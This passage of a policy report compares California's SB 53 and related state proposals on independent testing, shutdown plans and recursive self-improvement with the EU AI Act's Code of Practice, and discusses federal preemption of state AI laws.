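The laws could nevertheless make it easier to reuse evidence. If a Californian verification organisation tests a model for biological risk, the company can describe the work in its SB 53 transparency report and include the findings in its Model Report under the Code. For the test to count as an external evaluation under the Code, the organisation must also be independent of the company and meet the Code's requirements on skill, access and method. Being on a Californian list does not prove that it meets these conditions, though the AI Office might treat the listing as some evidence of independence.

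The state report of November 2026 proposes much larger changes. According to the Governor of California, it recommends that the state set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

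These proposals would bring California closer to the Code on independent testing, and closer to the AI Act on powers over dangerous models, since the Commission can already make a provider withdraw or recall one. They also reverse a decline in support for the "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS described that decline, which followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in an analysis running through June 2026. By September, Kuang reported, Newsom had revived the idea in an executive order.

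In other respects, the report's recommendations would take California beyond the Code. It recommends a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A signatory to the Code must tell the AI Office how it plans to use AI to develop its models, and must not proceed if the risks are unacceptable, but the Code has no separate cap on recursive self-improvement.

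State standards could also create duplicate work. If California prescribed a particular test of hacking ability and the AI Office considered a newer test state of the art, a company would have to run both. The Legislature could avoid this by accepting any evaluation that meets Appendix 3 of the Code, which would be the first real recognition clause between the two regimes. But California's rule would then depend partly on a text that European officials can revise, which legislators may not want.

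The recommendations do not bind any company yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party audits, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

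*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a more gradual approach and treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check what they say. The report counts the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

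Checking whether companies keep their promises is currently the weaker part of SB 53, because the law does not let the state examine a model. More detailed frameworks would make those promises easier to check and the text companies write for the EU Code easier to reuse, but companies may resist adding detail unless the law also lets them depart from their plans for good reason.

Some of the people involved know both regimes well. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the writers, co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. One writer has since joined Cal OES, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. These connections make it easier for ideas to spread between the EU and California, but only legislators can make compliance with one regime count toward the other.

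### Federal preemption

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

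An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The argument is strong against a president who acts alone but too broad for agencies, because a federal regulation can displace state law when Congress has authorized the agency to issue it.

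Congress is therefore the more serious threat to SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists risk management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard among the Act's provisions. The Act is still a bill, so developers must still comply with SB 53.

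The administration's position has shifted somewhat. According to CSIS, concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that Illinois's law goes further than the administration seems to want from the states, but thought it far from clear that the federal government would challenge it.

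Federal preemption would not change a company's duties in Europe, but it could change how well its American documents match them. If Congress replaced the state laws with mandatory independent audits, a company might have more evidence to reuse for EU compliance than it does under SB 53. If Congress displaced SB 53 and put little in its place, a signatory to the Code would still have to give the AI Office a full Framework and Model Reports, but its American customers could lose their legal right to see a published framework.
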